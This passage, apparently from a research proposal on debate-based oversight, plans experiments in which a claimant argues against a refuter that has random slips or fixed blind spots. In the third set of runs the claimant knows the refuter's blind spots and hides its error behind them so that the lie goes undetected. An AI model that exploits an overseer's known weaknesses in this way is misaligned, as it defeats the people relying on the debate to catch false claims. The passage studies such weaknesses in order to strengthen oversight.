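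A second set of runs would replace the random slips with permanent blind spots. The program would mark 5% of possible splits in advance, and the refuter would always pick the wrong half at those splits. If the errors in the total fall in random places, the refuter would again expose about 60% of them. Repeating each dispute three times would distinguish the two cases. With independent slips at a rate of 10%, the refuter would expose 94% of the lies at least once, while with permanent blind spots the figure would stay at 60%.

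In a third set of runs, the claimant would know the marked splits and could place the error behind one of them, which should bring the refuter's success close to zero. Similar runs would test the reverse case, an erratic claimant against a strong refuter. If language models played both roles, two controls used in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) would help. Debaters swap sides, and a debate between two identical copies of one model provides a baseline.

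Finally, a weaker language model could replace the artificially impaired refuter and argue each dispute several times. If its success rose with repetition as quickly as it would if its slips were independent, the slip-rate calculations would apply to it. If it kept losing the same disputes, its errors would be systematic, and a trained opponent could learn to find them.
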